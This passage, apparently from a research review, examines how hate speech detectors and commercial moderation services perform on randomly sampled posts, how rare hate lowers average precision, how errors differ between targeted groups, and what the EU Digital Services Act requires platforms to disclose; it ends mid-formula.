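The builders of annotated benchmarks usually searched for hateful posts, so the benchmarks contain a different mix of posts from the one a detector processes in use. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, avoided this by sampling tweets at random. They started with all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours beginning on 21 September 2022 and removed retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 from each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). The resulting dataset, HateDay, has 240,000 tweets.

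Three trained annotators classified each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under written guidelines, and the majority label was final. They also recorded which group each hateful tweet attacked. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, though agreement is easier when nearly every tweet is neutral. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

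The researchers tested Perspective, the most downloaded open classifiers for each language or country, and two small language models. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector gives hateful posts the highest scores. The mean was 87.2% on HateCheck's written test cases, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The HateDay mean includes some very weak detectors, but the best detector in each of the 12 settings still averaged only about 20%, from 6.5% in Turkish to 42.9% in India.

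### Why the score falls when hate is rare

To calculate average precision, we sort the posts from the highest score to the lowest. At each hateful post, we work out what share of the posts down to that point are hateful, and then we average these shares. If there are ten posts and the hateful ones come first, third and sixth, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so average precision is 0.72. If we replace each harmless post with ten others that have the same score, the hateful posts move to positions 1, 12 and 33, the shares become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/33, and average precision drops to 0.42. AUC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, is 0.81 in both cases.

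McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express the difference in two formulas, here in simplified notation:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

Average precision = 1 − h × average of FPR(t)/F(t)

The averages run over the scores t of the hateful posts. FPR(t) is the false positive rate with the threshold at t, F(t) is the share of all posts that score above t, and h is the share of all posts that are harmless. When hate is very rare, almost every post above the threshold is harmless, so F(t) is close to FPR(t). Average precision is then close to zero unless the detector produces hardly any false positives.

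A detector that ranks posts at random has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts, which is roughly 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. A score of 87.2% on HateCheck is therefore less impressive than it looks, while 9.4% on HateDay is poor but more than ten times the chance level.

The same effect appears at a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector catches 79% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 3.3% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 posts, the results depend heavily on prevalence:

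| Share of posts that are hateful | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (English HateCheck) | 54,510 | 1,023 | 98% |
| 10% | 7,900 | 2,970 | 73% |
| 1.7% (HateDay, India) | 1,343 | 3,244 | 29% |
| 0.7% (HateDay, average) | 553 | 3,277 | 14% |
| 0.2% (HateDay, Kenya) | 158 | 3,293 | 5% |

*Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* already warned of this problem in 2018. It reported precision and recall of about 82% on a test set that was half hateful, but noted that real life has thousands of safe tweets for each hateful one. The test results imply a false positive rate of about 18%. If one tweet in a thousand were hateful, about one in 216 flagged tweets would be correctly flagged.

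*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, allows a rough estimate of how much of the fall on HateDay comes from prevalence alone. It uses larger random samples, of 30,000 tweets per setting, and defines hate by Twitter's own policy. In the eight language samples, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of detector scores. If a platform flagged that top 3.2%, fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct. On a test set that was half hateful, about 94% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. Prevalence can therefore explain most of a very large fall in precision, even if the detector handles each kind of post as well as before.

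### What else goes wrong on random tweets

Prevalence doesn't fully explain how well detectors perform, since their results differ widely between settings with similar amounts of hate. In the follow-up, 0.60% of French tweets and 0.50% of Turkish tweets were hateful, but the best average precision was 31% in French and 2% in Turkish, a language Perspective doesn't officially support.

Detectors often give high scores to tweets that are offensive but not hateful. In HateDay, such tweets made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average setting. In English and Arabic, among others, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Detectors also gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman, and to replies that annotators couldn't judge without the rest of the conversation. A benchmark that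 contains few insults unrelated to identity will make a detector look better at recognising hate than it is.

For anyone choosing a detector, the order of the scores matters more than their level. These are the results for the six English detectors that were not general-purpose language models:

| Detector | Average precision, HateCheck | Average precision, HateDay (English) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on texts written to fool detectors | 98.7% | 4.2% ± 2.2 |
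| Perspective (identity attack score) | 95.1% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| BERTweet | 82.2% | 9.0% ± 3.9 |
| DeHateBERT | 75.0% | 7.2% ± 4.4 |
| BERT, trained on HateXplain | 74.3% | 2.5% ± 1.0 |
| IMSyPP | 65.9% | 0.6% ± 0.2 |

In English, the two detectors that scored lowest on HateCheck were also the weakest on HateDay's random tweets, but the HateCheck winner came fourth. HateDay's intervals are too wide to settle the order of the top four, however. In German, the same two detectors led on both tests, well ahead of the other four. Like the template tests of Perspective, HateCheck is better for ruling out bad detectors than for choosing among good ones.

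Larger language models have not solved the problem so far, but the two tested in HateDay had only 8 billion parameters, and the scoring method put them at a disadvantage. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This allows only four different scores, so many tweets tie, which gives a detector with finer scores an advantage in any measure of ranking.

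In the follow-up, Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, and found that it reached high recall only with very low precision. This may be partly due to the prompt, which described hate speech as often including "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. Some of the model's false positives could be correct under the prompt's broader definition. GPT-5.1 is also several releases old, so this result doesn't set a limit on what current models can do.

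Some apparent errors also come from the reference labels. In one breakdown of 423 hateful tweets from the follow-up, 169 had been called hateful by only one of the three annotators. The first author had reviewed every tweet that anyone marked as hateful, and that review evidently decided many of the final labels. A detector that perfectly reproduced the annotators' majority view would have missed those 169 tweets, or 40% of the group.

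### What a doubled false positive rate would mean

Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 posts in the 0.7% example mention a particular group, and 40 of those are hateful. If the detector has the same false positive rate for these posts as for others, it wrongly flags 65 of the 1,960 harmless ones. If the rate is twice as high, it wrongly flags 129, and the share of flagged posts about the group that are actually hateful falls from 33% to 20%. Across all posts, that share falls only from 14.4% to 14.2%. As with Meta's rate of wrongful removals, an overall figure can hide a large gap between groups.

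The rarity of hate also changes which kind of error is more common. With the doubled rate, the detector misses about 8 hateful posts about the group on the platform and wrongly flags 129 harmless ones. On a benchmark with 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts about the group, it would miss 210 and wrongly flag 66. A developer who counted errors on the benchmark would conclude that missed hate was the main problem, although the platform would have about 16 wrong flags for every missed post. One threat left online may still do more damage than several wrongful removals. But to know how many people each kind of error affects, a platform has to combine the error rates with the prevalence of hate in its own posts.

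Average precision is also a poor measure for comparing groups, because it is usually higher for a group that receives more hate. Using it to choose between models carries a related risk. McDermott and colleagues proved that when positive cases are much rarer in one group than in another, and the model is calibrated for the group where they are rare, the correction that raises overall average precision most will almost certainly be within the group where they are more common. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly selecting the change that most improved average precision helped the 5% group and made AUC worse for the 1% group, while selecting by AUC improved both. On four real datasets, none about hate speech, the pattern appeared where the groups' rates differed most, and results were mixed elsewhere. Choosing a hate speech detector by average precision on random posts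 may therefore favour the groups that are attacked most often.

### The groups in datasets and the groups under attack

Detectors may also do badly because researchers have focused on different groups from those people attack on the platform. In HateDay, the most common targets were political, racial and gender groups. Political hate, such as "Greens are vermin", made up 66% of all hate in German. In India, 41% of hate was religious, mostly against Muslims. Tonneau and colleagues compared these shares with the share of existing datasets that focus on each type of target. Political hate had a much larger share in HateDay in two-thirds of the 12 settings. Hate based on gender often had a larger share too, and religious hate had a smaller one.

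They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when there is no overlap, to measure how well the two sets of shares matched in each setting. This similarity had a correlation of 0.76 with detection performance on HateDay (p = 0.003). The number of labelled posts available had a correlation of −0.47 with performance, which was not statistically significant. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that covering the right targets may matter more than having more data.

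Twelve points are not enough to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.76 with 12 points runs from about 0.33 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be fairly weak or nearly perfect. The interval also assumes the points are independent, but the English and US settings used the same open classifiers and largely the same academic datasets.

The correlation could have other explanations. India had the best performance and by far the highest prevalence, which raises average precision by itself. Political hate may also be harder to detect because it resembles ordinary political insults. In that case, settings with a lot of it would match academic datasets poorly and have low scores even if the datasets made no difference. The proposed mechanism is also indirect. Perspective was the best detector in ten of the twelve settings, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that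 Jigsaw never documented where its training data came from, so the targets in academic datasets may be a poor guide to what Perspective learned.

At least one of the 12 points is unstable. The best detector for Nigeria had an average precision of 31% in HateDay, but its training data was labelled under a definition that HateDay's guidelines partly reused. When the follow-up applied Twitter's policy instead, no detector scored above 5% for Nigeria.

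The follow-up's definition of hate speech doesn't protect political groups, and under it 0.25% of German tweets were hateful, compared with 1.0% in HateDay. The most common targets became race, ethnicity and national origin, followed by gender. If attacks on parties and their supporters don't count as hate speech, the largest gap between the datasets and the platform disappears. The shortage of data on gender is more worrying for a fairness benchmark, since nearly every policy protects gender.

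### How many random posts would a group comparison need?

HateDay comes closest to measuring fairness when it analyzes the hateful tweets that the best detector did not place in its top 1% of scores. Political hate was overrepresented among these misses in 10 of the 12 settings and gender-based hate in 7, while religious hate was underrepresented in 10 and racial hate in 8. If each setting were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time, so the results for politics and religion are suggestive, but those for gender and race could easily be chance.

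The analysis covers broad categories and doesn't give a miss rate for any group. It also can't show whether a detector over-flags harmless posts about a group, because the annotators recorded groups only for hateful tweets. HateDay therefore can't test for bias by identity mention, which most fairness benchmarks measure.

Its samples would be too small for most group comparisons anyway. They contain from 31 hateful tweets in Kenya to 430 in India. If all 31 Kenyan tweets attacked the same group and the detector missed about half of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would still run from about 32% to 68%.

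The number of posts needed follows from the formula for a confidence interval. To measure a miss rate p to within a margin m, researchers need about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² hateful posts about the group. For a miss rate of 30%, that is 81 posts for a margin of 10 percentage points and 323 for a margin of 5. Dividing by the share of all posts that are hateful and attack the group gives the number of random posts to label:

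| Hateful share of all posts | Group's share of the hate | Random posts for ±10 points | Random posts for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 10% | 116,000 | 461,000 |
| 0.7% | 2% | 579,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.29% | 10% | 279,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.29% | 2% | 1.4 million | 5.6 million |

Comparing two groups requires more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 30% and 40%, researchers need about 350 hateful posts about each group. If a tenth of hateful posts target each group and 0.7% of all posts are hateful, researchers must label half a million random posts in a single language. The entire follow-up covers 540,000 tweets across 12 settings, a third of them chosen in proportion to early engagement. Tonneau and colleagues call it the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech research.

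The follow-up's random samples contain between 32 and 181 hateful tweets per language. The researchers compared languages by how much more often Twitter removed hateful tweets than other tweets. With so few hateful tweets, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 18 to 26 percentage points. A gap of 8 points in missed attacks on women, like the one Wang and Song found on matched sentences, would be too small to detect in samples of this size.

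False positives are easier to measure because researchers with access to a full day of tweets could search for a group's common names and draw a random sample from the results. About 1,200 harmless tweets would be enough to measure a false positive rate of 3.3% to within 1 point. If one tweet in 200 mentions the group, a random sample of 20,000 from all tweets would contain only about 100 that do, and the same rate would produce about three errors. The search would miss posts that refer to the group indirectly, so the sample would represent only posts that name it.

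There is no equally simple shortcut for measuring missed hate, because the relevant posts are the ones that searches and detectors fail to find. One compromise is to sample by detector score. *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets that records the targets of hate, draws on an archive of 1% of each day's Twitter posts from 2013 to 2022. For 500 of its tweets, the researchers ran an existing hate classifier and picked 50 at random from each tenth of the score range. This yields many more hateful tweets than random sampling, but researchers then have to weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and the weights can make the estimates very unstable. If 97% of tweets fell in the lowest tenth of the score range, each of the 50 tweets sampled from it would represent about 2% of the platform. A single hateful tweet among them would raise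 the estimate of missed hate above the total share of hate that HateDay found in any country or language.

The follow-up doesn't report detectors' errors by target either, but its data may allow a rough estimate of them. Annotators recorded which group each hateful tweet attacked, and the researchers deposited these annotations together with the detectors' scores. The 12 random samples contain about 1,000 hateful tweets in total. A category that received a fifth of the hate would have about 200, enough to measure a miss rate of 30% to within about 6 percentage points. The estimate would combine eight languages in which the same detector performs very differently, and it would cover only one day on Twitter in 2022.

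## What do audits of systems in use find?

An audit tests a system that a company sells or runs, usually without the company's help. Some auditors send benchmark texts to a commercial service, some post them in a live chat, and a few study what happened to real people's posts. The closer an audit gets to the actual removal of posts, the less the auditors can usually control or see.

### Benchmark texts sent to commercial services

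*Lost in Moderation* tested five moderation services that businesses can rent or use free. The audit sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, using about 105,000 different posts from four datasets. More than a million of the queries repeated misclassified posts with words hidden, to find out which words had caused the errors.

The table gives each service's false positive rate, followed by its false negative rate:

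| Service | ToxiGen | Social Bias Inference Corpus | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.3% / 56.0% (corrected) | 9.0% / 53.4% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% |
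| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% |

The paper reports error rates of 5.6% and 33.2% for OpenAI on ToxiGen. On data that are half hateful, those rates imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, a preliminary report by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), gives rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which imply an accuracy of 55.4%. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% fit the published accuracy and F1 score, so a misplaced decimal point is the likely cause of the mismatch.

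Perspective's false positive rate ranged from 1.2% to 42.3% depending on the dataset. ToxiGen's harmless statements rarely contain slurs or swearing, while HateXplain's builders found their posts by searching for suspicious words. A false positive rate for Perspective is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of posts. The low rate on Civil Comments may also make Perspective look more accurate than it is, since Jigsaw both built Perspective and released that dataset. Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had trained its service on Jigsaw's data too.

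The researchers meant every test set to be half hateful, although the HateXplain results imply that about 59% of that set was. Hate was far rarer in HateDay's random sample of tweets, so a much smaller share of the services' flags would be correct on a real platform than in these tests.

For groups, the paper mainly reports pinned AUC, which can mislead when groups differ in their share of hateful texts. Balancing each group's texts removes most of that problem. These are the results for three groups and the three strongest services:

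| Service | Black people, Civil Comments | Black people, HateXplain | LGBTQIA+ people, Civil Comments | LGBTQIA+ people, HateXplain | Women, Civil Comments | Women, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| OpenAI | 73% | 88% | 72% | 95% | 79% | 86% |
| Perspective | 87% | 77% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 89% |

Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all did worst on texts about LGBTQIA+ people in Civil Comments. On HateXplain, Amazon and OpenAI did best on that group, and Perspective was within a point of its best result. The HateXplain comparison covers only 1,748 posts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. An auditor who used only one of these datasets could therefore reach a different conclusion about which group the services treat worst than an auditor who used the other.

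The paper covers false positive rates by group only briefly. The services tended to over-flag texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and Google flagged up to 99% of harmless ToxiGen statements about Jewish or disabled people. Google's service may have been detecting topics rather than hate. The researchers list "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance" among its categories, and "tax" was among the words that contributed most to its false positives on HateXplain. They tried several configurations and still found heavy over-flagging, but they acknowledge in the preliminary report that they couldn't entirely rule out an error of their own. Even if the service was detecting topics, a customer who deleted everything that scored highly in any category would delete many harmless texts about these groups.

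The researchers also swapped identity words in Dixon and colleagues' templates and in HateXplain posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service compared with words for straight people, by an average of 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label. Whether a score counts as bias depends on the comparison sentence. Averaged across the services, "Being Black is fun" and "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" both scored 0.31. The first counts as slightly favourable treatment because "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, and the second as bias because "Being Straight is fun" scored 0.25.

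The services often missed hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latino people. But some of the apparent misses may not have been errors. Two of the researchers reread a sample of 1,086 false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Depending on the service, they judged the text not hateful in 7% to 12% of their codings and were unsure in another 12% to 18%.

These results agree with earlier benchmark findings that detectors over-flag texts about gay, Black and Jewish people, but they don't independently confirm those findings because the texts came from the same benchmarks. The audit does show that paid services share weaknesses with research models, which their customers could not have assumed.

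### Do moderation services agree with one another?

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. They included four general-purpose language models, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, nearly all of which also incited hostility towards its members, from mild suggestions to specific calls for harm. These are the average scores that six of the systems gave to the sentences about two of the groups:

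| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The systems' scores don't share a scale, so comparing two rows shows little about what each system would remove. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's service flags text scoring above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags text scoring above about 0.40. Comparing columns within a row is safer. OpenAI's average score nearly halved when the target changed from a religious group to a political one, while Mistral's hardly changed.

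That difference may reflect policy more than prejudice, since most hate speech rules protect religion but many don't protect political opinions. The researchers deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so each applied its own. The models agreed most on hate speech about sexual orientation, gender and race, which nearly all policies cover, and least on hate speech about groups defined by education, class or shared interests.

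On friendly sentences without slurs, most systems gave average scores below 0.02, a clear improvement on the early toxicity model that scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1, partly because some of the sentences were about groups such as white nationalists. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03. The higher score may not be a false positive, because many platforms prohibit praise of hate groups.

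As a result, the groups that are protected can change when a user switches websites. However, newer versions have since replaced the four general-purpose language models, and template sentences can't show how often the systems would disagree about ordinary posts.

### Film and television plots

Companies that run chatbots also use moderation services to block what their models write. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five services on seven datasets, two of which they built from material about films and television shows. The services were Perspective, OpenAI's, Google's, Anthropic's and a hosted version of Llama Guard. The researchers looked only at text that the services should have allowed and calculated

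Speech suppression of group g = (false positive rate on texts about g)/(false positive rate on all texts)

A ratio above 1 means that a service wrongly flags texts about the group more often than texts in general. The ratio understates the gap for large groups because their texts also count in the denominator. Suppose a service wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts about a group and 5% of other harmless texts. If the group accounts for 2% of all harmless texts, its ratio is 1.96, but if it accounts for half, the ratio is 1.33.

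Text about seven of the nine groups was wrongly flagged more often than other text. The seven included men and white people as well as women, non-white people, LGBT people, non-Christians and disabled people; the exceptions were straight people and Christians. This supports the benchmark finding that naming an identity raises the risk of a false positive, but shows that the risk isn't confined to minorities.

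The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm or health-related, text about LGBT or straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christians as violent or hateful. A hate speech benchmark that uses only the "hate" score would miss the first two problems, even though a flagged story about a disabled character would still be removed.

The services made fewer of these mistakes on text typical of generative AI than on short posts by users. But they often flagged television violence, even the kind that film ratings allow for teenagers. Proebsting and colleagues used realistic texts but sent them directly to the services, so the results don't show what any chatbot company blocked.

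### Hateful messages in a live chat

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested a platform's own moderation. On Twitch, a live video site, viewers talk in a chat beside the stream. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, which holds suspect messages for a moderator, and choose which kinds of content it should catch. The researchers opened channels that only they could see. One program posted messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod stopped and why. They used more than 107,000 comments from four datasets and sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025.

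With all the discrimination filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly stopped 16% of the harmless ones. As with Perspective, the false positive rate varied by dataset, from 2% on ToxiGen to 41% on DynaHate, whose messages were written to fool a detector.

The researchers also tested each of the four filters on the kind of hate it should catch. The table shows the share of hateful messages caught:

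| Filter | DynaHate | Social Bias Inference Corpus | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 44% | 22% | 3% |
| Misogyny | 26% | 27% | 4% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 21% | 17% | 7% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 25% | 32% | 6% |

The disability filter was the best of the four on DynaHate and the worst on ToxiGen. The combined results depend on the mix of datasets, and the paper reports them inconsistently. Its introduction says hate about race, ethnicity and religion was caught least often, at 12.3%, but the detailed results give a lower rate for disability, 10.6%. With all the filters on, AutoMod was better at stopping attacks on men, Black people and people with mental disabilities than attacks on other groups. This only partly agrees with *Lost in Moderation*, which found that hate against disabled people was among the most often missed.

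The audit gives clearer evidence that AutoMod missed posts because they contained no slurs. The researchers took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had let through and replaced the name of each group with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. When the researchers disguised sensitive words, for example by adding spaces or altering the spelling, its success rate fell from 100% to as little as 4%, although it still caught most disguised versions of very common slurs.

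AutoMod's heavy reliance on particular words also led it to stop harmless speech. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise prohibited words when a speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod stopped 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These rates apply only to sentences built around risky phrases. The 16% figure is a better, though still imperfect, guide to harmless chat in general. The results are consistent with the tests on reclaimed slurs, in which several systems flagged most uses regardless of what the speaker meant.

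The audit tested AutoMod without human moderators, who can normally release a message it has held or delete one it has missed. The researchers also didn't test a Twitch feature that learns from moderators' decisions. The audit therefore measures what the automated part of the system does before anyone intervenes.

### What happened to real posts and users

In *People Who Share Encounters with Racism Are Silenced Online by Humans and Machines*, Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) studied real posts from a social network for neighbours. When users described being the target of racism, five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged their posts as toxic. People also flagged such posts disproportionately, so sending them to human reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. In a further experiment, Black Americans who saw this kind of suppression thought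 less of the community and felt less at home in it.

This finding agrees with HateCheck, in which Perspective flagged most counter-speech. A person who reports being called a slur may have to repeat it, and a detector that reacts to the word will treat the victim's account like the attack. Benchmarks also predict too much moderation of legitimate speech for Black people. But the problem here depends on what people were describing, and a benchmark that sorts posts only by the group they mention would average these accounts with all other posts about Black people. The researchers ran the algorithms themselves, so the results show what the algorithms would have flagged, not what the network removed.

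*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) asked users about removals they had experienced. Conservative, transgender and Black users reported losing posts or accounts more often than others did. The posts conservatives lost often broke the rules, for example by containing misinformation or hate speech. Black users often lost posts about racism or racial justice. Transgender users lost posts about transgender issues and posts that sites had classified as adult even though the posts followed the guidelines.

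For Black and transgender users, the survey results match the over-moderation that benchmarks find. The "adult" removals also fit the tendency of moderation services to treat text about LGBT people as sexual. Nearly all fairness benchmarks leave out conservatives, so those benchmarks could not have predicted conservatives' experience. The conservatives' removals show that a higher removal rate does not necessarily mean a higher error rate.

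The survey relies on users' memories and their own accounts of why a post disappeared. Users rarely know whether a detector, a moderator or another user's complaint led to the removal. The survey covers removals for any reason, so it can't show how much of the difference came from hate speech detection. It also doesn't cover attacks that the platforms left up.

*Facebook's Race-Blind Practices Around Hate Speech Came at the Expense of Black Users* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents and interviews, describes findings by Facebook's own researchers. Facebook's rules treated attacks on all races and genders alike. According to the documents, its algorithms detected comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group, and failed to remove some of the most derogatory racist content. About 90% of the hate speech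 subject to removal consisted of contemptuous or similar statements about white people and men, according to a document from April 2020.

The 90% figure doesn't by itself prove unequal detection. If users posted 9,000 comments like "men are pigs" and 1,000 severe attacks on minorities, a detector that caught half of each would produce that share. The other findings are stronger evidence because they concern how the algorithms treated different attacks. The figure shows that a detector can apply neutral rules and still mostly catch abuse that does relatively little damage.

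Like the benchmarks, the documents show that detectors miss serious attacks on minorities. But HateCheck and ToxiGen contain no attacks on white people, so neither could have shown how detection of those attacks compares with detection of attacks on minorities, which is the comparison that worried Facebook's researchers. The Twitch audit did include attacks on men, and it also found that AutoMod caught them relatively well.

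One report also describes a gap by speaker identity. The NBC News article *Facebook Ignored Racial Bias Research, Employees Say* (Solon, 2020) described an internal test of proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. Users whose activity suggested that they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested that they were white. This gap is in the same direction as those in the 2019 dialect studies. However, the reporting doesn't establish how many of the disabled accounts had broken the rules, so the result isn't an error rate. The system also covered more than hate speech.

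By December 2020 Facebook had begun giving lower priority to contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Its systems have changed a great deal since then, so these documents are evidence only about Facebook's moderation around 2019 and 2020.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outside auditors can usually see the text that goes into a system and the score or decision that comes out. On Twitch, even that record was incomplete, because some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's log. Shukla and colleagues suspected that an earlier, undocumented blocklist had removed them. They reported early filtering rates of 55% for hate about sex, sexuality and gender and 1.5% for misogyny. Streamers who adjust AutoMod's settings might therefore have little influence over some messages about gay people.

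Auditors of rented services don't know what threshold each customer uses, or whether a flag leads to deletion, a warning or a place in a review queue. Human review may not be independent of the software. Kath and colleagues describe language models that summarise evidence for reviewers and draft explanations of decisions, so the same kind of mistake could occur in both detection and review.

Some inequalities arise before the detector makes a decision. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos (not TikTok's own system) and compared how it treats different languages. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of each video's speech and on-screen text. This limit cut off more of the text in Vietnamese videos than in English ones, a statistically significant difference.

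The final decisions alone provided no such evidence. Among harmless videos, the classifier wrongly flagged 4 of 46 in English and 2 of 12 whose language the software couldn't identify. This 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. An auditor who saw only the decisions would have had too few videos to detect even a fairly large bias, whereas the effect of the word limit could be measured on every video.

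### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest companies that run online services to publish regular reports on their moderation. If a service uses automated tools, it must describe the tools' purpose and safeguards and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break these indicators down by official EU language.

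The Act doesn't define the rate of error. Suppose that users post 100,000 harmless and 3,950 hateful messages, and a detector removes 50 of the harmless messages and 950 of the hateful ones. The platform could report that 5% of its removals were wrong, that it wrongly removed 0.05% of harmless messages, or that it missed 76% of hateful ones. All three are error rates, so readers can't compare a platform's figure with another platform's or with a benchmark unless they know which rate it reported.

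More importantly for fairness, the Act doesn't require error rates by the group a post mentions or attacks, or by the group its author belongs to. The breakdown by language can show that a detector works badly in Maltese, but not that it over-flags German posts by or about gay people. The largest platforms must assess whether their moderation systems create risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, but the Act doesn't prescribe how to measure those risks.

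Platforms also have to tell users why they removed a post and whether they used automation, and to send these explanations to a public database. The explanations cover only posts on which a platform acted, so researchers can't use them to find hate speech the platform missed. Platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints, but a group that complains less will appear to suffer fewer mistakes. If a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and one group complains about 20% of the removals but the other about only 5%, the platform will reverse at most 200 decisions for the first group and 50 for the second.

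The most promising provision is Article 40(4), which lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. Researchers could in principle request a random sample of posts with the detector's scores, the final decisions and the results of appeals, and label the groups themselves. *Lost in Moderation* points out that the right doesn't cover separate moderation services such as Perspective, so it wouldn't help researchers study a small forum that uses one.

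## When does a benchmark gap stand for practical harm?

A gap in a detector's error rates causes harm only when somebody acts on the errors. The amount of harm depends on the site's decisions and its users, and most benchmarks don't measure either.

### Following an error to its consequences

A detector's high score for a harmless post matters only if it exceeds the site's threshold, which may differ from the one researchers used. The site might then delete the post, warn its author or send it to a moderator, who may judge it harmless. If the site removes the post, its author can often appeal, but readers may have lost interest by the time the appeal succeeds. The harm also depends on what the post was for, since losing a post that asks where a gay teenager can sleep tonight could be much more serious than losing a joke about a pub quiz.

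Two hypothetical sites run the same detector at the same threshold. Each month, each site receives 10,000 harmless posts about a group and 10,000 other harmless posts. The detector flags 10% of the harmless posts about the group and 3% of the others. Site A deletes every flagged post automatically. Site B holds flagged posts for moderators, who release 95% of the harmless ones within ten minutes. On both sites, 10% of authors whose posts are removed appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed.

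| Harmless posts | Site A, about the group | Site A, other | Site B, about the group | Site B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Removed | 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 15 |
| Still gone after appeals | 920 | 276 | 46 | 14 |

The benchmark gap is 7 points on both sites, but the difference in lost posts is 644 a month on site A and 32 on site B.

The ratio between the two kinds of post stays at about 3.3 throughout, because review and appeals treat them alike. They may not. If site B's moderators also react badly to reclaimed slurs, they might release only 80% of the harmless posts about the group, and would then remove 200 of them against 15 others. In general,

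difference in the share of harmless posts lost = FPR₁ × r₁ − FPR₂ × r₂

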